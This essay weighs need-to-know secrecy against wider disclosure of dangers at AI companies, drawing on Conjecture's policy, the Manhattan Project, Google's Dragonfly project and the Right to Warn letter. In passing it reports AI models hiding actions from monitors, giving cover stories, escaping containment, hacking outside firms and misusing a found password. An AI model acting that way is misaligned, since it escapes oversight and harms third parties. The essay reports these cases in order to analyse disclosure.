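An undated version of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* keeps "need to know" as the default among colleagues. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of highly capable AI, and expressly excludes risks to the company's reputation. An employee who is asked directly should admit that she is following a secrecy policy and explain why. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job. The company aimed the rules at accidental leaks and left protection against spies to later policies.

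Even so, these rules could hide a danger from the people it affects. Conjecture classifies whole projects because single ideas are hard to track, and everything related to a secret project is secret unless the people who know about it agree in writing to exempt it. If a team on such a project noticed that its model deceives its testers, colleagues working with a similar model would not hear about it until the team agreed on an exemption, even if the finding would not help anyone train a network faster.

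Conjecture also makes it easier to restrict a project than to make it public. Anyone can ask for a new project to start as secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Making a private project public requires the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. This makes sense for a technique, which nobody can take back once it is out, but less sense for a warning about a model, which loses much of its value if it arrives late.

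### Whether warnings speed up the race

Warning the public about AI can itself be an attention hazard in a broader sense. Anyone who says that advanced AI may be powerful enough to end humanity also implies that it will be very powerful, and some listeners will mainly remember that part. Each public warning might therefore lead another competitor to start developing it.

The founding of OpenAI is probably the best evidence for this. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following February Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In December 2015 the two men and several others founded OpenAI, partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, to control the technology alone.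 In 2021 former OpenAI employees worried about safety founded Anthropic. Two of the leading frontier companies were therefore started by people who took the danger seriously.

It is harder to say how much this sped up the race. Google had bought DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and the commercial rewards would surely have drawn in other companies. Warnings also persuaded some people to work on safety who might otherwise have done something else. The listeners who founded companies had unusual amounts of money or technical skill, and an account manager at Anthropic who learns about extinction risk is not going to start a rival laboratory.

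The hazard was probably greater when few people took advanced AI seriously. Most people can now judge its power by using it, and even MIRI's leaders credited the release of ChatGPT with changing the conversation. Bostrom warned that talking about an idea can do harm even after it is public, because it draws more attention to the idea. That is still a good reason to be careful with a specific route to a biological weapon, but it hardly justifies keeping the general argument from employees whose chief executive has published it.

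### Weights, methods and knowledge of danger

The strongest practical case for restricting access concerns model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a five-level security scale like the one Jeffrey Ladish used in his talk. It describes about 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights, and recommends keeping copies on fewer systems and giving fewer people access to them. A year later, Anthropic introduced stricter protections alongside Claude Opus 4, including a second person's approval for access to the weights and limits on how quickly data can leave its systems. The RAND paper focuses mainly on human thieves, but since OpenAI's models broke out of containment in July 2026, a company also has to consider what its own models can reach.

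Most employees, such as salespeople, never need to copy the model weights, so restricting access to them hinders work less than restricting knowledge of methods does. Conjecture admitted in its own policy that almost all ideas are "brain food", valuable mainly because colleagues can build on them, and that asking many people about a problem helps a lot.

Knowing that a model is dangerous is different from knowing how to build it. The sentence "in tests, the model sometimes hid its actions from the monitors" contains no weights or training method, so a thief could not build anything with it. He would learn that the company has a capable model and a problem, which might embarrass the company or interest a rival, but neither outcome makes a catastrophe much more likely.

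The distinction is harder to draw for a detailed account of how the model got past the monitors, because the same account could help someone repeat the trick. At companies where models write most of the code, the models may also read internal documents, so a description of the monitoring could reach the system the company wants to monitor. Hackers can also steal staff discussions, as one did from an internal OpenAI forum in 2023. These risks are a reason to restrict the detailed account, but only a weak reason to withhold the one-sentence version from employees who work with the model.

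### What secrecy achieved in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, applied the need-to-know rule on a scale that no AI company has approached. About 130,000 people worked on it at its height, and most of them did not know what they were making.

Physicists had tried secrecy before the army took over. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined, and in April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The number was high enough, in principle, to sustain a chain reaction. Within days Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the German military about the possibility of a new explosive. This is one of the clearest historical examples of an idea hazard.

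In 1940 American physicists began to hold back papers. They withheld Enrico Fermi's finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result with graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference the secrecy made, partly because some German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement.

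Concealment can also show an adversary where to look, a danger Bostrom later described. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals no longer carried work on fission. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, though Soviet spies had already reported on British work by then.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, considered compartmentalisation the heart of security. Germany learned little about the project, as far as anyone knows, but the Soviet Union learned a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, separately did the same, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied sketches. The Soviet Union tested a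 close copy of the weapon in 1949.

No need-to-know list would have excluded Fuchs, because he needed the information for his work. Groves's defenders can answer that the spies did their worst damage at Los Alamos, where the rule was weakest because the director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted on fairly open discussion among the scientists. That is fair about Greenglass, who learned more than a machinist needed. But Oppenheimer wanted open discussion because the scientists had to solve each other's problems, and a more tightly divided laboratory might have taken longer to build the bomb.

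Secrecy nearly caused a fatal accident at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, as the physicist Richard Feynman recounted in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. The army had told the plant's staff almost nothing about the purpose of their work. Its officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required and that the plant would never have that much in one place, so they concluded that it was safe to store. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium far more readily, which means that a much smaller quantity can start a chain reaction in solution. Such a reaction could kill everyone nearby with radiation, though it would not destroy a city. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw workers moving containers of uranium solution and realised that they did not know about the danger.

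Scientists at Los Alamos calculated the safe quantities, and Feynman travelled to Oak Ridge to explain them. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the army objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the process worked. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman believed that people could not obey safety rules unless they understood the reasons for them. Once the engineers learned about neutrons, they redesigned the plant.

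Feynman had a similar experience at Los Alamos with the young technicians who ran his calculating machines. They had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they invented better methods, worked through the night and solved nine problems in three months. Feynman was an entertaining speaker recalling events from thirty years earlier, so his figures may be inexact, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the story is evidence against the assumption that people work just as well without knowing what their work is for.

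People who knew the Manhattan Project's purpose did not always reconsider it. Bostrom writes that Feynman later thought he had been right to join while Hitler might get a bomb, but had failed morally by not thinking again once that danger had passed.

### What a safety briefing has to reveal

Defenders of need-to-know have a good reply to the Oak Ridge story. The workers needed to know how to store uranium safely, so anyone applying the rule properly would have told them. Feynman could explain safe storage without revealing the design of the bomb. An AI company could likewise tell its security engineers that a model has tried to copy files out of its test environment, and what the attempt looked like in the logs, without explaining how it trained the model or giving them access to the weights. A sales team might need to know only which uses of the model worry the evaluators and whom to call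 if a customer asks for one.

Such briefings carry some risk. Once the engineers at Oak Ridge understood why they had to keep the uranium apart, a clever one could guess what it was for. Safety work can also be cover for a spy. George Koval, a Soviet agent who had joined the US Army, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, a job that took him through much of the site. A frontier company that gives its safety and security staff wide access would have to vet them as carefully as the researchers who design its models.

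The weakness of this reply is that somebody has to judge who needs to know. A manager can do that well only if she understands both the secret and the other person's job. The army officers at Oak Ridge controlled the information but didn't know enough physics to see that the workers were in danger, and the workers could not ask about a hazard they had never heard of. They found out because Segrè visited. At a small company, Conjecture's coordinator, who can see every secret project, might notice such a danger as Segrè did, but he would also have to know what an access log looks like to the engineer who reads it at night. At a company with thousands of employees, someone who has read the unredacted test results would probably have to spend time with each team and ask what it would do differently if it had read them too.

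## The case for limiting disclosure to protect the company

A need-to-know rule can protect the public from a dangerous fact, but also a company from competitors, lawsuits, nervous investors and its own employees. Managers would say the two purposes overlap. Anthropic's founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted by Boston 25 News, that they started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". If a careful company loses its lead, its money or its best researchers, a less careful one may take its place. On this view, a manager who keeps a damaging finding quiet may be acting for everyone's safety. The argument works only if the company is more careful than its rivals, which outsiders can hardly judge if it withholds its findings.

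### Trade secrets, dissent and false alarms

Protecting trade secrets is a well-documented reason for limiting disclosure. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that explains a training method to all its staff may weaken its case against a rival who obtains it. Anthropic lists trade secrets among its grounds for removing passages from published Risk Reports. Amodei said on a podcast in 2023 that the company tightly restricts the information that really needs protection and tries to stay open about the rest, according to 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Test results can also be commercially sensitive, because a rival who learns what an unreleased model can do knows roughly what it has to match.

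Managers also have to run the company when employees disagree. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's software helped the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. An executive could conclude that telling everyone about a contested project lets its strongest opponents block it, even though the owners hold her responsible for the result. The idea that today's AI companies share this motive is inferred from such episodes, and there is some evidence against it. According to 董, Amodei gives long talks to Anthropic's staff twice a month and often writes bluntly on the company's messaging system, and the company has kept growing.

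A warning may also be wrong. If evaluators run 200 tests on a safe model and each test has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, they should expect about four false alarms. If the company immediately sent every alarm to all staff, people would soon learn to ignore them. This argument is an inference from how testing works, but an incident in Anthropic's prospectus illustrates it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

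An employee who heard only about the break-in might have concluded that the model had turned against its makers. But a security engineer needs to hear about a break-in before it has been fully explained. A company can limit misunderstanding and still alert its engineers early by labelling the finding as unconfirmed and sending it first to the people who would act on it.

### What a lawyer would worry about

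A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other AI developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents to prove what it knew, and an email in which an engineer calls a model uncontrollable would help their case. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, a jury can add punitive damages if a senior manager consciously disregarded other people's safety. A company's lawyer would therefore prefer an engineer to bring an alarming result to her instead of writing to the whole team about it. Requests for legal advice are usually confidential, but a company can lose that protection by circulating them widely.

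Anthropic has warned investors that customers might sue over harm done by an AI agent even if they had set up or supervised the agent themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These warnings document the legal exposure, but the claim that fear of it keeps findings from staff is an inference.

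Google acted on such a fear in a case unrelated to AI. In March 2018 it found a flaw that might have exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts on Google+, its social network. Its legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators at once. Google, which said it had found no sign of misuse, kept quiet until October, when the Wall Street Journal reported the flaw. Its silence led shareholders to sue. In 2021 an appeals court let part of their case proceed, because Google's parent, Alphabet, had kept describing such failures as something that could happen after one already had. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

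### How a share offering changes what staff may hear

American securities law restricts what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, it cited the rule that permits such notices and gave no price or number of shares. It also limited some of its 22 underwriters to four bankers each on the deal. According to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026), one person involved thought the company probably feared leaks, and said the banks found a way round the limit. Amodei still published his essay about slowing down AI that September, so the restrictions are a poor reason for silence on the general danger.

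Insider-trading law gives a company a lasting reason to tell its staff less. An employee may not trade on unpublished information that would affect the share price. If executives at a company with 5,300 employees told all of them that the next flagship model had failed its containment tests, every employee would become an insider, and any of them might illegally sell shares.

Anthropic has found a way to keep talking to its employees. Most of them must eventually sell their shares through preset trading plans, which fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. They could sell 10% of their shares on the day of listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they need a plan. The law requires at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending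 this to 60 for many employees. Companies normally use such plans only for senior executives, if at all. 董 cites a law firm's finding that only 13% of companies in the S&P 100 index require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade only through them.

The plans are partly meant, according to Mint, to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly. Anthropic's employees have given up some freedom to sell in exchange for hearing more, which suggests that a listed company can avoid much of the securities-law objection. But an employee can adopt a plan only while she has no important unpublished information, so someone who has just read an alarming test result would have to wait. The published explanations also concern finances and news that could move the share price, so it is an inference that Anthropic will use the same freedom to discuss safety tests.

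### The prospectus compared with what staff say

Securities law also forces companies to disclose important information, because investors can sue if a registration statement leaves it out. For Anthropic, this meant describing the risk of extinction in a legal document. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) speculated about how the lawyers would word it. The State of AI, a small news site, pointed out that Evan Hubinger had written that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" only weeks before the company had to describe its risks in a document its officers and directors would sign.

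The resulting section on risk ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, by Mills's count. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, said he had not seen a disclosure like the one on existential risk before, according to Asianet Newsable's *SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI Risk Disclosures*. Many of the subjects that Anthropic covered came up again a month later, when unnamed employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios about unreleased models:

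| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What employees have said |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose existential risks | Hubinger puts the chance above 10% within a decade |
| Hidden behaviour | Models have become better at concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline" | The most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a cover story |
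| Control | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures | Tests have found unreleased models difficult or impossible to contain |
| Profit | Success depends on having the best models, which could conflict with safety practices | Executives may choose profits over safety |

Anthropic mostly told investors what could happen, while the employees described what they said was already happening. Anthropic wrote that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns about extinction, which leaves unclear whether the company shares those concerns. thezvi complains about this and adds that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Its chief executive, Amodei, has been blunter elsewhere, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

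Some of the difference has innocent explanations. Lawyers write most risk sections in terms of what "could" or "may" happen, and a company can't support a probability of extinction the way it supports a revenue figure. The employees who spoke to Axios also worked at two companies, so some of what they described may have happened only at OpenAI. Still, after the Google+ case, a careful lawyer would want to know whether any of those tests took place at Anthropic before the offering closed. The prospectus also doesn't show whether Anthropic's employees knew about particular results.

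Most of those employees now own shares that could lose value on bad news. The shares fell below the offering price for the first time on 24 November, the day the Axios report appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The report may have contributed little to the fall, because AI shares were already falling and Anthropic's had lost 8.5% the previous Friday. But an employee with most of her savings in the company has a reason to hesitate before passing on a rumour about a failed test, even without an instruction from management.

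### Antitrust and talk of slowing down

According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release and not to give in to business pressure.

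An agreement among rivals to slow down could break the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, because it would delay products that customers want to buy. A good motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the problem. Companies may lobby the government together for a law that slows all of them. A private understanding between two chief executives would be much riskier, and a staff message describing one could become evidence.

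Antitrust law is well established, but its effect on what AI companies tell their staff is an inference. Altman still told OpenAI's employees in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Antitrust concerns also apply to only a small part of what staff might want to know. An employer generally can't form an illegal agreement with its own employees, so the law gives a company no reason to keep a test result from its security engineers.

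### Google's Dragonfly project

The best-documented case of a technology company shutting out its privacy and security staff is Google's Dragonfly project, which concerned censorship and surveillance, not existential risk. Dragonfly was a planned search app for phones in China that would block thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "Nobel Prize", link each search to the user's phone number and track the user's location. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* is based on interviews with four people who worked on the project, three of them anonymous. The fourth, Yonatan Zunger, was an engineer who had spent 14 years at Google.

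A handful of executives began discussing the plan in 2016, and engineers joined early the next year. Google briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees, and warned some of them that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the project with colleagues outside it. Zunger said that managers kept the project's teams apart and discouraged them from communicating, even about technical problems, except through the staff of Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China. Two of the sources said that Google's leaders often discussed Dragonfly only aloud and took no notes at high-level meetings.

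Google's legal, privacy and security teams normally review every new product. In January 2017 Zunger was assigned to write Dragonfly's privacy review. He and his colleagues, a team of six to eight, planned to check whether the system could keep out hackers and whether users would control their own data. Zunger recalled that Beaumont replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The team went ahead anyway, and its report concluded that Google would have to operate as part of the Chinese state's system of policing and surveillance, and would find it difficult or impossible to resist official requests for data.

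Zunger planned to present these findings to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The meeting was postponed several times and took place in late June 2017, but nobody told Zunger or the security team about it. He believed this was deliberate. By then he had decided to take a job elsewhere.

Some information also failed to reach the top of the company. Beaumont told Dragonfly's staff that Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, had said he wanted to return to China, but they were forbidden to ask Brin about it. Brin later said he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press revealed it. Two of the sources suspected Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position to reassure them.

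One employee described the leadership's motive: "Their biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations." This is a subordinate's account of what executives thought, and Beaumont did not respond to requests for comment. Zunger also believed the restrictions were meant to prevent objections.

Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions, but after the article appeared it denied sidelining the teams. It said that it had consulted many privacy and security engineers, that Dragonfly was exploratory, and that the project had never reached the final privacy review, which Google said it never cuts short. Google could well have consulted engineers and still left them out of the key meeting. Its claim that the work was merely exploratory is harder to believe, since managers had told staff to have the search engine ready to launch between January and April 2019, or sooner.

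The project stayed secret for more than 18 months, until The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. Employees protested, and human rights groups and senators condemned the plan. That December, The Intercept reported that Google's privacy staff had learned from the press about a source of Chinese search data that the project used. It also reported that Google cut off the engineers' access to the data after the privacy staff complained. In July 2019, a Google vice-president told a Senate committee that the company had ended Dragonfly.

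An AI company could hide a frightening test result with the same methods, but Dragonfly is only weak evidence that any company has done so. Everyone Google briefed could understand what was wrong with a list of forbidden words. It is harder to see the danger in a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, even with all the data. Dragonfly also put users in China at risk, far from the executives in California. An executive who hides an extinction risk is in danger from it too, so he has a stronger reason to listen to warnings.

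### What researchers may publish

Companies also control what their researchers publish, which affects other employees because they may learn about a colleague's findings only from the paper. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review of "sensitive topics" earlier that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Google already checked papers for trade secrets, so the new review must have had some other purpose. According to Reuters, Google asked authors in at least three cases not to present its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "strike a positive tone".

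Google DeepMind's later restrictions were more clearly commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made approval harder to get. Competition could easily explain an embargo of that length, since a new method can lose much of its value in six months. Some of the researchers also described blocked papers, including one about a weakness in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind did not block papers on security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected developer time to respond.

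### Confidential reports of danger

A company can give any of these reasons honestly and still hide a danger. The worse a finding is, the more it helps a plaintiff, upsets staff and could hurt the share price. Companies are therefore likely to face the most pressure to withhold the findings that people most need to hear about.

Defenders of confidentiality can reply that a company can report a danger without publishing it, by telling a board committee, an outside evaluator or a regulator in confidence. American aviation has had a system like this since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details, then passes on warnings to those who can act on them. An AI company could similarly leave its training methods out of its reports.

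This answers the trade-secret objection well, but confidential channels can fail, as one did at Dragonfly. Zunger's privacy review was such a channel, and his report never got the hearing he had planned because other people controlled the meeting. A channel needs a recipient whom the head of the project can't exclude. It also needs employees who are willing to use it, and those who fear seeming alarmist may not be.

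Even a good reporting channel may inform the board but not the engineer who reads the access logs. NASA deals with this by sending warnings back to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. An AI company could do the same for employees who work with the model. Its lawyers might worry that such a warning would appear in court, but if the company gave no warning and the model did harm, they would have to explain why the company had known about the danger and not told its own staff.

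## The case for telling all staff, governments and the public

People who want wider disclosure mostly accept that companies should guard their model weights and training methods. They disagree with the cautious manager about who should be told that a model is dangerous. Some of their reasons apply to everyone, since a catastrophe would kill people whether or not they knew about the risk. Others apply especially to employees, who help build the technology and could stop.

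### Why employees have a claim to know

Since the 1980s, the US Hazard Communication Standard has required employers to tell workers which hazardous chemicals they may be exposed to at work and to train them to handle those chemicals. A manufacturer may keep a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but it must disclose what the chemical can do to people. An AI company could likewise describe a model's behaviour while keeping its own methods secret.

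The comparison with workplace hazards fails because workers who learn about a toxic solvent can protect themselves, for example by wearing gloves. An accountant at an AI company who learns about a risk of extinction is as exposed as before, and no more exposed than people outside the company. The risk to staff is therefore a reason to tell everyone, and doesn't give staff a special claim to the information.

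Staff have a better claim to be told because they are often the first to see a danger. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, the model was so capable that many of the company's tests could no longer measure it properly, so the company relied partly on reports from employees who were using it. In the system card, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic called these reports "inherently subjective". It also wrote that its models had on rare occasions done things they were clearly not allowed to do, and in even rarer cases had seemed to hide this deliberately. An engineer who knows about such behaviour is more likely to report it, although she may also mistake an ordinary bug for concealment.

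The last argument is that people can't properly consent to a job unless they know what it may lead to. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, went to Los Alamos because he feared a German atomic bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, and he left. He could make that choice because he knew what the laboratory was building and heard that the original reason for it no longer applied. Most workers on the Manhattan Project knew neither. Historians usually count Rotblat as the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience, which suggests that informing staff need not lead many of them to quit.

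It is harder to settle how much an employee must know for her consent to count. The general argument that AI could cause extinction is probably enough for someone deciding whether to take a job, and Anthropic's staff can read it in their chief executive's essays. But an engineer who accepted a remote danger when she joined might not accept a closer one, for instance if the newest model had repeatedly broken out of its test environment. On this view, a company should tell its staff about any finding that would change a reasonable person's decision to stay. That would require disclosing far less than all test results, but the managers who decide what to disclose have a reason to withhold such findings, because they want staff to stay.

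### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories wrote that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Until governments oversaw them effectively, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet, and ordinary whistleblower protection concentrated on illegal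 acts, while nobody had yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through money they have already earned, such as vested shares.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
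3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take such concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other channels have failed.

The signatories agreed that anyone who reports a risk should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed, but held that employees should remain free to go to the public until then.

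In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, set out which information each principle covers. He separated trade secrets, which would help another company copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. If people at a company told each other openly that they didn't care whether its AI made fair decisions, the third principle would let an employee repeat this outside, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. For the fourth principle, he imagined an employee called Eve who reports a concern through the anonymous channel. When the company fails to respond within the 30 days allowed, she talks to a reporter and shares as little confidential detail as possible. Saunders thought she would be wrong to skip the channel and post a rant that gave away intellectual property.

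All four principles protect people who already know something. A company could follow them all and still show its test results to only 20 people. Supporters of wider disclosure can use the same arithmetic as defenders of need-to-know. If each informed employee independently has a 1% chance per year of speaking up about a danger that management is hiding, the chance that at least one speaks up in a given year is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. A larger group makes leaks of training methods more likely in the same way, so the kind of information the group holds matters a great deal.

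### Models in use before the public hears of them

The argument for telling outsiders depends mostly on internal deployment, a company's use of its own AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that companies will use their most advanced systems before anyone else can, and may never release some of them. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that automates their work can improve its models faster and pull further ahead, so it has a growing incentive to keep its best model to itself. Outsiders who judge progress by the products on sale would then learn of dangerous advances late.

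The Apollo report concentrated on two dangers: that a system covertly pursuing its own goals might help design its successors without anyone detecting it, and that a company might accumulate enough power to threaten democratic government before the government noticed. It came out in 2025, more than a year before OpenAI and Anthropic employees described their fears about unreleased models to Axios.

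Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published its system card on 7 April 2026, 42 days after it opened an early version to widespread internal use on 24 February. Before that internal release, the company held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. In the six weeks before the public announcement, Anthropic's staff had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself.

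Six weeks is not very long, and part of the delay had a good purpose. Some partner companies used the model for several weeks before the announcement, so they could look for flaws in their own software before attackers knew what to expect. But the six weeks are counted from the start of widespread use, and a smaller group at Anthropic presumably had the model earlier.

Anthropic's 30-day rule for publishing a risk analysis of some internal models was already in force. A critical post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, finds it unclear whether the company broke this rule, partly because the policy set no deadline for deciding whether the rule covered a model. The policy also required a risk analysis for any public deployment of a much more capable model, and the post makes a stronger case that Anthropic broke this second rule by giving partners Mythos weeks before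 it published the analysis. The policy did not define “public”, so Anthropic could reply that a release to a few partners doesn't count.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows how a much longer gap could arise. One of the two models involved was an "internal-only research prototype" that OpenAI never meant to release, according to a company statement quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Without a release, there may never have been a system card. The public heard about the model because it had broken into another company. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and called in law enforcement before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked Modal Labs. Advance notice that the model existed might not have prevented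 either break-in, but the people who had to deal with the break-ins worked outside OpenAI and could not have asked about the model.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who also signed the Right to Warn letter, made the most sweeping case for telling outsiders in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he thought there was a good chance that a company would train such a system before 2030. His post also appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he leads.

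He estimated that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after developing it. He expected company leaders to wait longer with AGI, because they would fear a public backlash, more determined competitors and an order to stop. He predicted that only the leadership, the security staff and a few isolated teams would know what the newest system could do, so most of the company's employees would know no more than the public.

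A few dozen people would therefore have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and choose which worries to dismiss. They would consult few outside experts, because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thought the people in charge would probably end up with a misaligned system that they believed was safe. Some alignment failures lead a system to stop its makers from noticing the failure, and he argued that even one of these could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its makers.

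His next reason was that, even if the system worked as intended, the same few people could use it to take over the American government. They might also be tempted to use it for smaller things, such as asking how to avoid going on trial for risks they had taken earlier.

He had once accepted the objection that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he thought that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out about progress regardless of what the American public was told. He pointed out that Stalin had learned more about the Manhattan Project than Congress had.

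Kokotajlo wanted chief executives to promise never to train AGI in secret. He wanted companies to publish their best internal test scores once models reached a certain level, but not weights or code. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models a company was using internally. The company would also publish a safety case, a written argument that it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission. He guessed that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower onto the safety problem, though he was less sure of his proposals than of the argument behind them.

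Kokotajlo's claim about rivals is probably the weakest part of his case. The Soviet Union had excellent spies at Los Alamos, but it doesn't follow that American AI companies know as much about each other. A company that learned a competitor had automated its research might well change its plans. His argument about power is also open to doubt. A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that power would still belong to whoever chose the system's goals, and that telling the president might simply hand it to him. Kokotajlo admitted that the same small group would still make the decisions, but he expected publicity to bring more people into the debate before those decisions were made. The case for having more people check the system's safety holds despite both objections.

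### What companies would disclose, and to whom

Apollo's researchers proposed a more modest measure, which they called targeted transparency. A company would share the capabilities of its internal systems, its evaluation results and its safety measures with "select stakeholders", including staff with the right clearance and the relevant government agencies. It would do so in detailed safety documents and in a system card written before internal use began. For Mythos, this would have meant a system card by 24 February. The researchers drew on industries such as pesticides and dangerous biological agents, and suggested that governments might offer energy supplies and better security in return for the information.

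The proposal supports telling governments but gives little support to telling all staff. Stix and colleagues also wanted companies to limit access to their most advanced systems according to need and possibly security clearance. A salesperson would learn no more under their scheme than under an ordinary need-to-know rule.

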